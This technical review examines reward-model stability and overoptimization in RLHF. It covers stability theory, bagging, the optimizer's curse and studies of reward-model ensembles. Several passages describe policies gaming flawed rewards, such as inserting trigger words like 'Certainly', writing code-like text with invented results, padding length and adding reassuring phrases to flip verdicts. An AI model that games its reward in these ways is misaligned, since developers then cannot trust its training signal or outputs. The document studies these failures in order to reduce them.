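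In *Stability and Optimization Error of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Pairwise Learning*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2019) extended the analysis to losses on pairs of items and found a trade-off for convex losses. The optimization error (how far training remains from the minimum) plus twice the stability bound is at least the smallest error any method could achieve with n examples. Extremely stable training must therefore converge slowly. In *Simple Stochastic and Online Gradient Descent Algorithms for Pairwise Learning*, Yang, Lei and colleagues (2021) proved stability results, including for losses that are neither smooth nor convex, for a procedure that needs less computation because it pairs each item only with the previous one.

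These theorems limit how much the result, averaged over random seeds, can change when one training example changes. They therefore don't limit how much two runs on the same data with different seeds can disagree.

### Bagging

Developers can also use bagging to stabilize a procedure even if they can't prove anything about the procedure itself. Bagging trains many models on random samples of the training data and averages their predictions. Subbagging is a version in which each sample contains part of the data without repeats. *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2024) proves that bagging stabilizes any procedure whose predictions lie in a fixed range, however unstable the individual models are.

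An average-case stability guarantee limits the share of training examples whose removal would change a prediction by more than ε. The limit holds for every dataset and every test input, but a few examples can still have a large influence.

Suppose the models predict the probability that response A beats response B, and each trains on a share q of the comparisons. With an unlimited number of models, the number of comparisons whose removal would change the averaged probability by more than ε is at most about

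q / (4(1 − q)ε²).

If each model uses half of the data, at most about 100 comparisons can each change the probability by more than five percentage points. This limit doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so it is 0.2% of 50,000 comparisons and 0.01% of a million.

The result holds because removing comparison i from the dataset has the same effect as averaging only over the models trained without it. This changes the average much only if the predictions depend strongly on whether comparison i was in the sample. The predictions lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 1/4. Whether one comparison is in the sample is nearly unrelated to whether another is, so each influential comparison must account for a separate part of that variance, which limits how many influential comparisons there can be.

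If a developer resampled annotators instead of comparisons, the limit would be about 100 annotators, or 8% of a pool of 1,220. Even a well-stabilized model could therefore depend noticeably on dozens of them.

Each model in bagging trains on less data and may be less accurate. The guarantee also assumes enough models to make their average almost exact. The average of k probabilities can vary between repetitions with a standard deviation of up to 0.5/√k, which is about 22 percentage points for five models and two for 500. Training hundreds of large reward models would be very expensive, although several scoring layers can share one frozen base.

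The stability guarantee for bagging does not cover averaging models that differ only in their seed or data order. Soloff and colleagues note that if every sample is a reshuffled copy of the full dataset, the averaged model is only as stable as the original procedure.

### Why stable scores can give unstable rankings

A small change in the scores can reverse a ranking when two candidates are nearly tied. In the experiment with reshuffled training data, two replies about a running routine had an average margin of 0.003. The linear model's guarantee allows a change of 0.004 when a single comparison is removed, which would be enough to reverse that ranking. Bagging makes the scores more stable but doesn't remove near-ties.

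*Building a stable classifier with the inflated argmax* (Soloff, Barber and Willett, 2025) lets a model return more than one winner. The ordinary argmax returns the candidate with the highest score. The inflated argmax returns every candidate that could lead all the others by at least ε/√2 if the list of scores moved by a distance of less than ε.

For two candidates, this means returning both if their scores differ by less than ε/√2, and otherwise returning only the higher-scoring one. To switch from returning only A to returning only B, the difference between the scores must change by at least √2 · ε, which requires the list of scores to move by at least ε. If removing a comparison moves the scores by less than ε, the old and new answers therefore share at least one candidate.

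Soloff and colleagues combine this rule with bagging. They count a removal as harmful only if the new set of winners has no overlap with the old one. For L candidates, n training examples and a share q of the data in each sample, the proportion of harmful removals is at most

(1/ε²) · (1 − 1/L)/(n − 1) · q/(1 − q).

With two responses, 50,000 comparisons, half of the data in each sample and ε = 0.05, at most 0.4% of removals are harmful. In return, the model declares a tie when the probability of preferring either response is between 48.2% and 51.8%.

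A rule that always returned every candidate would be perfectly stable but useless for choosing between them, as would a reward model that scored everything 0. Soloff and colleagues therefore designed the inflated argmax to return a single winner as often as possible.

Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to leaderboards in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*. Their inflated top-k rule keeps the k − 1 highest candidates and applies the inflated argmax to the rest, so the list can exceed k candidates when there is a near-tie for kth place. They prove that no rule with the same stability guarantee and a few natural properties returns exactly k candidates more often. For a full ranking, their method returns every order that repeated use of the inflated argmax allows. The result resembles the rank spreads on Arena's leaderboard.

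The protection depends on ε, and a value large enough for one removed vote is far too small for a redraw. Liang and colleagues show that when each voter picks one favourite, removing a vote moves the list of vote shares by at most √2/n. With ε set to this bound, the rule reports a tie between two candidates only if they are less than one vote apart.

If A beats B by 5,001 votes to 4,999, A is the only winner under the rule, although B could easily win in a fresh sample. For the rule to account for a redraw, its threshold would have to match the sampling error.

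### Tests of bagging and the inflated argmax

Edelhertz, Nguyen and McCormick (2026) compared these methods in *Evaluating Ensemble Methods for Algorithmic Stability Under Data Perturbations*. They trained classifiers to assign one of five causes of death from interviews with relatives, using 6,115 deaths for training and 1,726 in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania, for testing. For subbagging, they averaged 500 models, each trained on half of the data. They then removed single deaths from the training set or resampled the whole set, and measured how often the predictions changed.

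Subbagging greatly improved the unstable classifiers but made the stable ones slightly worse, because they had little instability to remove and the random choice of 500 samples added some.

One decision tree shows how much the answer depends on the kind of redraw.

| Change to the training data | Single tree, predictions changed | With subbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one death | 0.2% | 1.3% |
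| Resample all the deaths | 31.7% | 12.5% |

Resampling the data showed that nearly a third of this tree's predictions depended on the sample, and that subbagging removed more than half of this instability. A developer who only removed one example at a time would have called the tree extremely stable and rejected subbagging. A low leave-one-out figure is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay stable when trained on a new dataset, at least for models such as trees that change in jumps.

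Subbagging helped less with the most ambiguous deaths, which lay close to the boundary between two causes. Combining it with the inflated argmax most consistently reduced the instability to near zero, while the inflated argmax alone often did little. Part of the improvement depends on the measure, under which two sets of causes were fully consistent if one contained the other. Under a stricter measure that penalizes any difference between the sets, the inflated argmax helped much less.

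Subbagging may not require developers to give up much data. For a small neural network, Edelhertz and colleagues found that samples with 95% of the data gave about as much stability as samples with 50%. They also tried an ensemble of decision trees that all fit the full training set almost equally well. When they removed groups of examples from a set of home loan applications, this ensemble lowered the share of changed predictions from 4.1% to 0.5%, as did subbagging, but they found no case where the ensemble was better than subbagging overall.

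None of these tests used reward models. Subbagging might help the retrained reward models that picked different winners from the same responses, since they resemble the unstable classifiers, but the size of the gain is unknown.

### Where the guarantees stop for neural reward models

The linear result relies on strong convexity: the objective must curve upwards by at least a fixed amount in every direction. The penalty λ‖w‖² provides that curvature when the loss is already convex. A neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights, so the same penalty doesn't guarantee a single minimum, and removing one comparison could send training to a different minimum. The derivation therefore no longer limits how unstable a neural reward model can be, though the model may still be stable.

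Even where the guarantee holds, it can be too loose to be useful. β grows with B²/λ, and real feature vectors rarely have a norm as small as B = 1. If a base model produces 2,048 features with a typical size of 1, their norm is about 45 and B² is about 2,048. With λ = 0.01 and 50,000 comparisons, β is about 8, which is larger than most margins. Dividing the features by 45 would bring β back to 0.004, but with the same λ, the penalty for producing the same margins would be about 2,000 times as strong.

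The theory also takes the features as given. It bounds the effect of redrawing comparisons on top of one base model, but doesn't cover the effect of a different pretraining run or of starting from Gemma instead of Llama.

A penalty can even turn visible disagreement between retrained models into an error they all share. In the earlier two-weight example, training fixed only the sum of the weights on correctness (a) and length (b). A penalty on a² + b² would make every run end with a = b, because equal weights give the smallest penalty for a given sum. The retrained models would then agree on everything, but they would all give length as much weight as correctness.

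With a = b = 0.5, an answer that is two units longer and one unit less correct gets a margin of −0.5 + 1 = 0.5, which gives it a 62% chance of being preferred. Every redraw would favour the worse answer. The penalty made the model stable without adding any evidence about whether people value length or correctness.

Uniform stability still applies to the unusual text that a policy writes late in training, provided the text's features stay within the norm bound B. The bagging theorem applies to that text without this condition. The generalization bound doesn't apply, because it compares training examples with new examples from the same source. A linear reward model could therefore have provably stable scores on a policy's responses and still rank them badly.

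### Stability analyses of RLHF

Two papers from 2026 apply stability theory to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy using human preferences. Li and colleagues study how much worse a policy does because it is trained on only a sample of n prompts. They assume that the true reward is known and linear in fixed features, so their theorems cover redrawing the prompts but not the comparisons. The policy maximizes the usual KL-penalized reward.

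The guarantees also require the sampled prompts to cover the features well. Under the strongest assumption, the responses to a typical prompt vary in every direction of the feature space, and enough prompts then identify the true reward exactly. For 2,048 features with norm at most 1 and true weights with norm at most 1, the formula for the required number of prompts gives roughly 25 trillion, even if the responses vary equally in every direction.

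A more realistic assumption is that the part of a response's features that the prompts fail to cover shrinks as the developer adds prompts. Under this assumption, the shortfall in the policy's objective falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Stochastic gradient training with T steps adds a term proportional to T^(−1/8), so halving that term takes 256 times as many steps.

Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, replace the single reward with a game between two policies, each trained to write the preferred response. The objective also penalizes risk, so a policy that usually wins but sometimes loses badly can score lower than a more consistent one. Horwitz and colleagues prove that the trained policy is stable and that its error falls roughly in proportion to 1/n, faster than the 1/√n rate for sampled prompts.

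The faster rate depends on the KL penalty, which has the same role here as λ‖w‖² in the linear reward model. The penalty must outweigh a term that depends on the players' attitude to risk, and the game then has exactly one equilibrium. The analysis also assumes finite sets of prompts and responses, and access to a preference model that gives the probability of preferring one response to another. If that model overrates long answers, the equilibrium policy will favour them too, however stable the training is.

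## Does an unstable reward model make overoptimization worse?

Instability makes overoptimization worse because a policy that moves towards high scores also moves towards errors specific to one training run of the reward model. But the policy can just as easily exploit errors that every redraw would repeat, and making the reward model perfectly stable would remove only the run-specific ones.

### The optimizer's curse

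Suppose 16 responses are equally good, and a reward model's scores for them differ only because of random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring response will look about 1.77 points better than average. This is the winner's curse, which management researchers also call "post-decision surprise" or the "optimizer's curse". *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces the term "optimizer's curse" to a 2006 paper by Smith and Winkler.

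To see how much of the curse comes from instability, write the score of a response as

score = q + s + e,

where q is the true quality, s is the shared error that every redrawn model would repeat, and e is the error peculiar to one draw. Suppose that all three vary independently and normally from response to response, with variances of 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The score then has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. For best-of-16, the rest follows in three steps:

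1. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages 1.77, so the chosen response scores 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50 on average with the model that chose it.
2. Each part contributes to that 2.50 in proportion to its variance. Quality supplies half (1.25), and the two errors supply a quarter each (about 0.62).
3. A redrawn model has the same q and s but a new e, which averages zero for this response. It therefore gives a score of 1.87.

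The first model overstates the quality of its choice by 1.25 points, and the redrawn model exposes only half of that. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general formula for the overstatement,

(1 − h²) · σ · κ,

where h² is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences, σ is the standard deviation of the scores, and κ is the average of the largest of n standard normal draws. As *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, κ never exceeds √(2 log n) and comes close to it for large n, so the overstatement grows slowly as the developer samples more responses.

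Changing the two error variances shows what stability is worth.

| Shared error (variance) | Draw-specific error (variance) | Score from the model that chose | Score from a redrawn model | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 0 | 1 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.16 | 2.16 | 1.44 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |

The first three rows give the same true quality because they contain the same total amount of error. The model in the second row is perfectly stable, but optimizing against it loses just as much true quality, and no redraw would reveal the problem. Removing only the draw-specific error from the model in the first row raises true quality from 1.25 to 1.44. Removing the shared error as well raises it to 1.77.

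In the first row, 75% of the reported gain remains under the redrawn model. That share is fairly realistic, since it is about the same as in Eisenstein and colleagues' best-of-64 test with summaries.

### How Gao and colleagues measured overoptimization

In this simple model, true quality never falls. It rises from 1.25 with best-of-16 to 2.29 with best-of-1,000. But Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that true quality rises and then falls as a policy is optimized further, so real reward models must have errors that the simple model leaves out.

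Measuring the fall with people would have taken a very large number of human labels, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model was InstructGPT's six-billion-parameter reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons, and then optimized a policy against each proxy. They could use the gold model to score as many of the policy's responses as they liked.

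With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score closely followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α describes how fast quality rises at first, and β describes how fast the gains diminish. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), where it equals α²/(4β). Halving β therefore doubles the peak score and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

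Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons raised the gold scores, and larger proxies generally improved faster. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but making four passes through the same comparisons was no better than making one. The size of the policy made less difference. A policy with six billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

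The benefit of extra data is consistent with instability being harmful, but it doesn't isolate the effect of instability. Extra comparisons reduce sampling error, but they can also correct errors that every proxy would otherwise share. The experiment also treats the gold model as correct by definition, so it leaves out an important shared error, which occurs when annotators consistently prefer answers that only look good. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

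They also calculated the effect of collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model k times during reinforcement learning. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, the final gold score is higher by βd log k. The gain comes from correcting errors on text the policy has recently started to write. Fresh comparisons don't change α, so the ordinary optimizer's curse remains.

Similar curves appear without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the formula used for reinforcement learning to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's judgments used to measure quality. Correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization and may have made it worse, so a bias toward long answers can't be the only error these policies exploited.

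### Why true quality can fall

When the proxy's error is normally distributed and independent of quality, a higher proxy score means higher quality on average. The gold score can therefore fall only if the errors have a different distribution or depend on quality. Gao and colleagues thought most of the fall came from policies producing text unlike what the proxy was trained on.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examined the first possibility. It defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance that a response's error exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion responses. A policy that produces them once in a thousand responses, and otherwise stays the same, raises its average score by about 1.5 points. Its KL divergence from the original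 policy is about 0.013 nats. If the errors were standard normal, the same divergence would raise the average by at most 0.16 points.

True quality barely changes, because 99.9% of the responses are the same as before. By exploiting even rarer errors, the policy can gain the same 1.5 points with arbitrarily little KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues therefore prove that a KL penalty can't guarantee any improvement when the errors are heavy-tailed. They also prove that when the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, true quality grows without limit as the penalty gets weaker, provided that quality has no upper bound. Neither result depends on whether the same errors would recur in a redraw.

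The researchers looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model and the seven-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores on 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. They also searched for token sequences with extreme scores but found none worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average score by only about 0.02. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors but don't prove them, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible texts.

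If the tails are light, the fall in Gao and colleagues' experiment probably comes from errors that depend on quality. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of average quality have errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality. Even so, keeping only the responses that score above 1 gives an average quality of about 0.74, while keeping only those that score above 4 gives about 0.32. Very high scores nearly always come from mediocre responses with large errors. (The paper says that quality eventually returns to the starting average of 0. In fact it climbs slowly back towards 1, but a truly excellent response remains a negligible part of the selection.)

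This example suggests how instability could contribute to a real fall in quality. Retrained reward models disagree more as reinforcement learning moves the policy away from familiar text, so the errors specific to each draw are probably larger on unfamiliar text. If that text is also mediocre, selecting the highest scores favours it more and more. However, the errors that all the models share could grow in the same way.

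### Stable models with a bias

Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that a model can be accurate and perfectly stable but still mislead whoever optimizes against it. Their first example, a straight line fitted to a curve that suddenly drops, also applies to answer length. Suppose quality rises steadily from 0 to 1 as an answer grows to 99% of the maximum length, then falls back to 0. A straight line fitted to unlimited data, with all lengths equally common, has a typical error of only 0.06. But a policy that maximizes predicted quality writes answers of the maximum length, which have a predicted quality of 0.995 and a true quality of 0.

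Every redraw would produce the same line, so the fit would be stable. The line is almost exactly right for 99% of lengths, but the policy moves to the lengths where the line is wrong. A held-out test set would barely show the error, because few of its answers would be that long.

In the paper's second example, a penalty on large weights makes every retrained model repeat the same error and wrongly predict the same improvement, as it did for the earlier reward model with weights for correctness and length.

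To test this on a realistic problem, Bastani and colleagues simulated the assignment of refugees to 43 American locations. They designed the simulation so that no plan could raise total employment. Models trained on the simulated data still predicted gains of around 60% from the plans they recommended. When the researchers checked a plan with models fitted to resampled data, those models also predicted substantial gains. Of 53 management papers that evaluated decisions with models in this way, 19 cited stability to support their results.

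A single reward model can also change its verdict when someone rewords the responses. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) uses "instability" in this sense. In one of its examples, a reward model correctly preferred the answer that the Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776. The verdict reversed after researchers added a warning to that answer and a line to the wrong answer calling it helpful and safe. A policy could learn to write such lines itself. If the preference data taught the model to reward reassuring phrases, retraining on redrawn data might well produce the same weakness. The retrained models would then agree with each other both before and after the edits, even though the later verdict is wrong.

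### Fixed errors and fresh noise

Training a reward model with a different seed might have produced a different error, but the policy is optimized against only the model from this run, so it earns the same undeserved reward whenever it writes the kind of response that model overrates. An LLM judge that samples its verdicts also makes errors that vary from call to call.

Suppose response A is truly better than response B by 0.5 points. If a fixed error adds one point to B, B scores 0.5 higher every time the policy tries the two, and training favours it. If instead each score has fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1, the noise largely averages out over many tries. After 100 tries of each response, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of 0.14, so A's 0.5-point advantage is clear.

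This protection comes from repeated scoring. In best-of-n, fresh noise distorts the selection as much as a fixed error of the same size, unless the developer averages several scores for each response. Lowering an LLM judge's temperature does not provide this protection, because it can turn fresh noise into a fixed error.

The best evidence on fixed and fresh errors comes from automatic checkers that mark an answer right or wrong. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on sums with decimals and corrupted an accurate checker. Randomly reversing 20% or 50% of the marks on correct answers, or on incorrect ones, mostly delayed learning. Accepting any answer that contained a particular word did far more damage. When the word was "Certainly", training levelled off early because the model learned to add the word and then gained little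 from correct arithmetic. When it was "python", the model learned to write code-like text followed by an invented result. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, reports a final success rate of 0.6% for the "python" model, compared with 64.3% for "Certainly" and 85.6% for an accurate checker.

A checker's initial error rate poorly predicted how much it would harm training. A checker that rarely made mistakes at first could still ruin training if the policy could find and repeat the behaviour that triggered them. The policy did not learn to exploit a trigger word that worked only half the time.

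Gupta and Joshi explain the milder effect of random errors with a simple formula. If a checker wrongly accepts a share a of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share b of correct ones, a correct answer still earns more on average than an incorrect one by

J = 1 − a − b.

Random errors shrink this difference but don't reverse it while J is above zero. One of the reviewed studies reversed the rewards for 40% of questions, so J was 0.2. A Qwen model with seven billion parameters still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.9% without the errors. The formula doesn't fully predict the results, though, because a Llama model collapsed when only 30% of rewards were reversed.

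Whether a policy finds an error in the judge can also depend on chance, even when the error stays the same across runs. In another study from the review, researchers ran the same training ten times on mathematics problems, with a judge that marked answers right or wrong. Five runs collapsed, mostly because the policy started to return empty answers. A developer who ran the training only once might therefore have missed the problem by chance.

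Unlike checkers, reward models give graded scores and judge matters of taste. But a trained reward model's draw-specific errors stay fixed while the policy trains against it, so they should behave more like the trigger words than like the random reversals. Switching to a newly trained reward model during training would remove the reward for exploiting those errors, but not for exploiting errors that both reward models share.

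### Experiments that vary the data

In the most direct recent test, Aouad and colleagues (2026) updated Gao and colleagues' design. They increased the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, each with 300 pairs of responses. For each trained reward model, they found the value of n, up to 8,192, at which best-of-n gave the highest gold score on 128 new prompts. This peak grew in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, increasing M from 600 to 4,800 helps slightly more than increasing it from 4,800 to 38,400. For the smallest reward model, the curve explained about 99% of the variation in the peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57%.

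Aouad and colleagues then added noise by drawing each label from the Bradley–Terry model, so that about a third differed from the gold model's real preference. The peak still grew in the same way, although the fit was slightly looser. This agrees with their theory, in which random labelling errors cancel out as comparisons accumulate. But when Wu swapped labels in a dataset of fixed size, the gain from best-of-n shrank as the share of wrong labels rose.

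Neither experiment isolates instability. Aouad and colleagues kept the same initial weights and order of comparisons for each size of reward model, so their results show how the peak depends on the amount of data, but not how much it would vary between datasets of the same size. Adding prompts can also reduce shared errors, as in Gao and colleagues' experiment. A cleaner test would train several reward models on separate samples of equal size, optimize a policy against each, and score each policy with the other reward models and with the gold model. The gap between a policy's score from its own reward model and its scores from the others would measure the overstatement specific to one sample, and the gap between the others' scores and the gold score would measure the overstatement they share. Researchers don't yet seem to have run the equivalent test with reward models trained on judgments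 from different pools of annotators.

### General preference models

Some developers replace the reward model with a general preference model, which takes two responses as input and returns the probability that one is preferred to the other. It can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, which no set of scores can. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) argue in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* that this flexibility leaves larger errors for a policy to exploit.

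In Formenti and colleagues' example, annotators compare every pair among K responses n times. A general preference model estimates each pair separately, from n votes. A reward model estimates one score per response, so it combines the votes from all K − 1 pairs that include that response. If the true preferences follow from such scores, their bound on the largest error is greater for the general model by a factor that grows like √K.

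The limits are worst cases, but typical errors follow the same pattern. With 16 responses, 100 votes per pair and preferences close to even, the standard error of an estimated preference is 5 percentage points for the general model and about 1.8 points for the reward model. More votes would remove these draw-specific errors. But if people's preferences really are circular, the reward model also has an error that no number of votes can correct. A real preference model is a neural network that learns from similar pairs, so its disadvantage is probably smaller than in the example.

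Formenti and colleagues also tested how well disagreement between models predicts errors. They trained five preference models on separate sets of prompts, averaged their predictions, and compared the results with the verdicts of a language model that stood in for human judgment. The averaged predictions were wrong on 24.3% of new comparisons. The error rate was 40.6% in the tenth of comparisons with the most disagreement and 8.0% in the tenth with the least. Disagreement therefore helped identify errors, but the tenth with the most disagreement contained only about 17% of them.

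The researchers then trained two language models to write pairs of responses, rewarding one for disagreement among the preference models and the other for agreement. The average variance of the predictions nearly tripled, from 0.0051 to 0.0139. But in a smaller sample of these pairs, the average verdict was wrong 19.4% of the time, compared with 34.3% before training. Language models can therefore learn to write text on which preference models disagree more, even while the average verdict becomes more accurate.

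## Do ensembles and caution about uncertainty prevent overoptimization?

Ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimization but don't reliably prevent it. Averaging several models removes much of the error that differs between them, and a cautious developer can also lower the score of any response the models disagree on. Neither step corrects errors that all the models share, so a policy can still exploit them.

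### How an ensemble combines its scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared three rules for combining the models' scores: the mean, the minimum, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation.

Suppose five reward models all give response A a score of 2, and give response B scores of 5, 2, 1.5, 1.5 and 1.

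| Rule | Response A | Response B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2 | 2.2 | B |
| Median | 2 | 1.5 | A |
| Minimum | 2 | 1 | A |
| Mean minus half the variance | 2 | 1.17 | A |
| Mean minus the standard deviation | 2 | 0.76 | A |

Only the mean rule selects B, because one model's score of 5 raises B's average. The other rules protect against that score if it is an error, but they also reject B if it is a good response that only that model scored correctly. The rules that use the spread of scores also penalize differences between the models' zero points, unless the developer removes those differences first.

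Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty are all related to one formula. Imagine an opponent who can give more weight to the models with the lowest scores, but pays a price β for each unit of KL divergence from equal weights. The worst that the opponent can do to a response is

−β · log(average of e^(−rᵢ/β)),

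where rᵢ is the score from model i. When β is very large, this equals the mean, and as β approaches zero it becomes the minimum. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β.

Real scores may not be normally distributed, in which case the variance penalty can be too harsh. For response B with β = 0.25, the exact formula gives 1.34, while the variance penalty gives about −1.9, lower than any of the five models' scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because a few scores provide little information about the distribution's shape beyond its mean and variance. Even the variance estimate has a typical relative error of about 71% with five models and 32% with twenty.

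### What averaging can't remove

If each model's error has variance σ² and any two models' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error of k models is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k²:

[kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ²] / k² = σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k).

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero, but ρσ² remains. With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.5, the variance is 1 for one model, 0.6 for five and 0.525 for twenty, and it never falls below 0.5.

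The earlier best-of-16 example has this same correlation, because its shared and draw-specific errors each had a variance of 0.5. One reward model selected responses with an average true quality of 1.25. An ensemble of five would raise that to about 1.40, and an unlimited ensemble to 1.44. Five models therefore provide about three quarters of the gain possible from ensembling, but even an unlimited ensemble falls short of the 1.77 that a reward model without error would achieve.

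Disagreement between the models measures only the error that averaging can reduce. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, show that when the models have the same zero point, the expected variance among their scores is

σ²(1 − ρ)(k − 1)/k.

For five models with σ² = 1 and uncorrelated errors, this disagreement is 0.8 and the average's error variance is 0.2. Raising ρ to 0.9 lowers the disagreement to 0.08 but raises the error variance to 0.92, so the ensemble looks more certain even though it is much less accurate.

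Afrin and Shihab also prove that scores alone can't reveal an error that all the models share. If five models all give a response 3 points, its true quality could be 3, or it could be 1 with every model overrating it by 2. The scores are the same in both cases, so the developer needs outside evidence to tell which is true.

How much error the models share depends on what the developer redraws. Five models that differ only in seed have learned from the same comparisons, so they share the sampling error in that data. Training each model on a separate fifth of the data makes their sampling errors differ, but gives each model roughly five times the sampling variance. Averaging the five models brings the variance back to about that of a single model trained on all the data, so splitting the data can expose sampling error without reducing it.

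### From a negative result to a partial success

An early test found that disagreement among the members of an ensemble was a poor warning sign. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) started every member from the same 417-million-parameter pretrained model, then gave each a new random scoring layer and its own random half of the comparisons. Hoping to need fewer human labels, they selected the comparisons on which the members disagreed most. With a budget of 4,096 comparisons, the resulting reward model was no better than one trained on comparisons chosen at random.

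To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human labels with labels from a model whose preference probabilities they knew exactly. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. Giving members different halves of the data made no significant difference. They suspected that the members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. These experiments did not settle whether averaging the members' predictions would help a policy.

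Coste and colleagues tested this the following year in an open-source version of Gao and colleagues' design. A reward model with seven billion parameters, rather than people, labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. In one version, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. They then trained five reward models on identical data with different seeds, and used them to optimize a policy with 1.4 billion parameters. Most of the results come from reward models with only 44 million parameters.

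In best-of-n with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three rules (mean, minimum and variance penalty) beat the average single model. The final gold score was about 30% higher with clean labels and up to 75% higher with reversed labels. The gold score never declined when the minimum or the variance penalty was used, but it did decline with the mean when the model was trained on reversed labels.

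Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminated it only with a small KL penalty of 0.01. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which held back the policy's improvement considerably.

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data to test whether it matters how an ensemble's members differ. They built ensembles of five from their grid of 25 reward models. The members of some ensembles had different pretraining seeds, while the members of others shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning seed. A larger reward model then scored the summaries chosen by best-of-n against ordinary ones. The chosen summary scored higher 85.3% of the time with a single model, 87.3% with an ensemble of fine-tuning seeds and 90% with an ensemble of pretraining seeds. The rule for combining the members'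 scores mattered little, though the mean was usually at or near the top and the minimum generally did worse.

During reinforcement learning, the larger reward model's scores often fell while the reward used to train the policy kept rising. This happened most with single reward models and least with ensembles of pretraining seeds, where only the smallest models were affected. PaLM 2, which was not trained on the preference data, detected more of these declines. The larger reward model was trained on the same comparisons as the ensembles, so it probably shared some of their errors.

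Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for faults in what the policies wrote:

- Chat policies wrote about half their answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and annotators had not favoured them.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, although annotators had only slightly preferred longer ones. They also copied more from the posts.
- Policies trained to write factually consistent news summaries made them shorter and left out numbers, so there was less to get wrong.

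These policies were trained against the mean score of five reward models, each with a different pretraining seed. Policies trained against three of the five models individually also produced lists about half the time, so averaging did not prevent this. The data showed no preference for lists, which suggests that the models made the same extrapolation error once the policy's outputs moved away from text like their training data.

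### Why the two studies reached different conclusions

| | Coste and colleagues | Eisenstein and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | A reward model, with or without random reversals | People |
| Differences between members | Fine-tuning seed | Fine-tuning or pretraining seed |
| Measure of quality | The reward model that supplied the labels | A larger reward model, PaLM 2 and features of the text |
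| Largest n in best-of-n | 12,500 | 64 |
| Best-of-n result | No decline with the minimum or variance penalty | Higher quality than with a single model |
| Reinforcement learning result | No decline with cautious rules and a small KL penalty | Fewer declines, but shared faults remained |

The results conflict less than they appear to, because both teams found that ensembles improved best-of-n sampling and that a policy could still overoptimize an ensemble during reinforcement learning.

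Different measures of quality probably explain much of the remaining difference. Coste and colleagues, like Gao and colleagues, treated the reward model that supplied the labels as the true measure of quality, so a policy that exploited its faults would have appeared to improve. Eisenstein and colleagues could find such faults because they measured the text itself.

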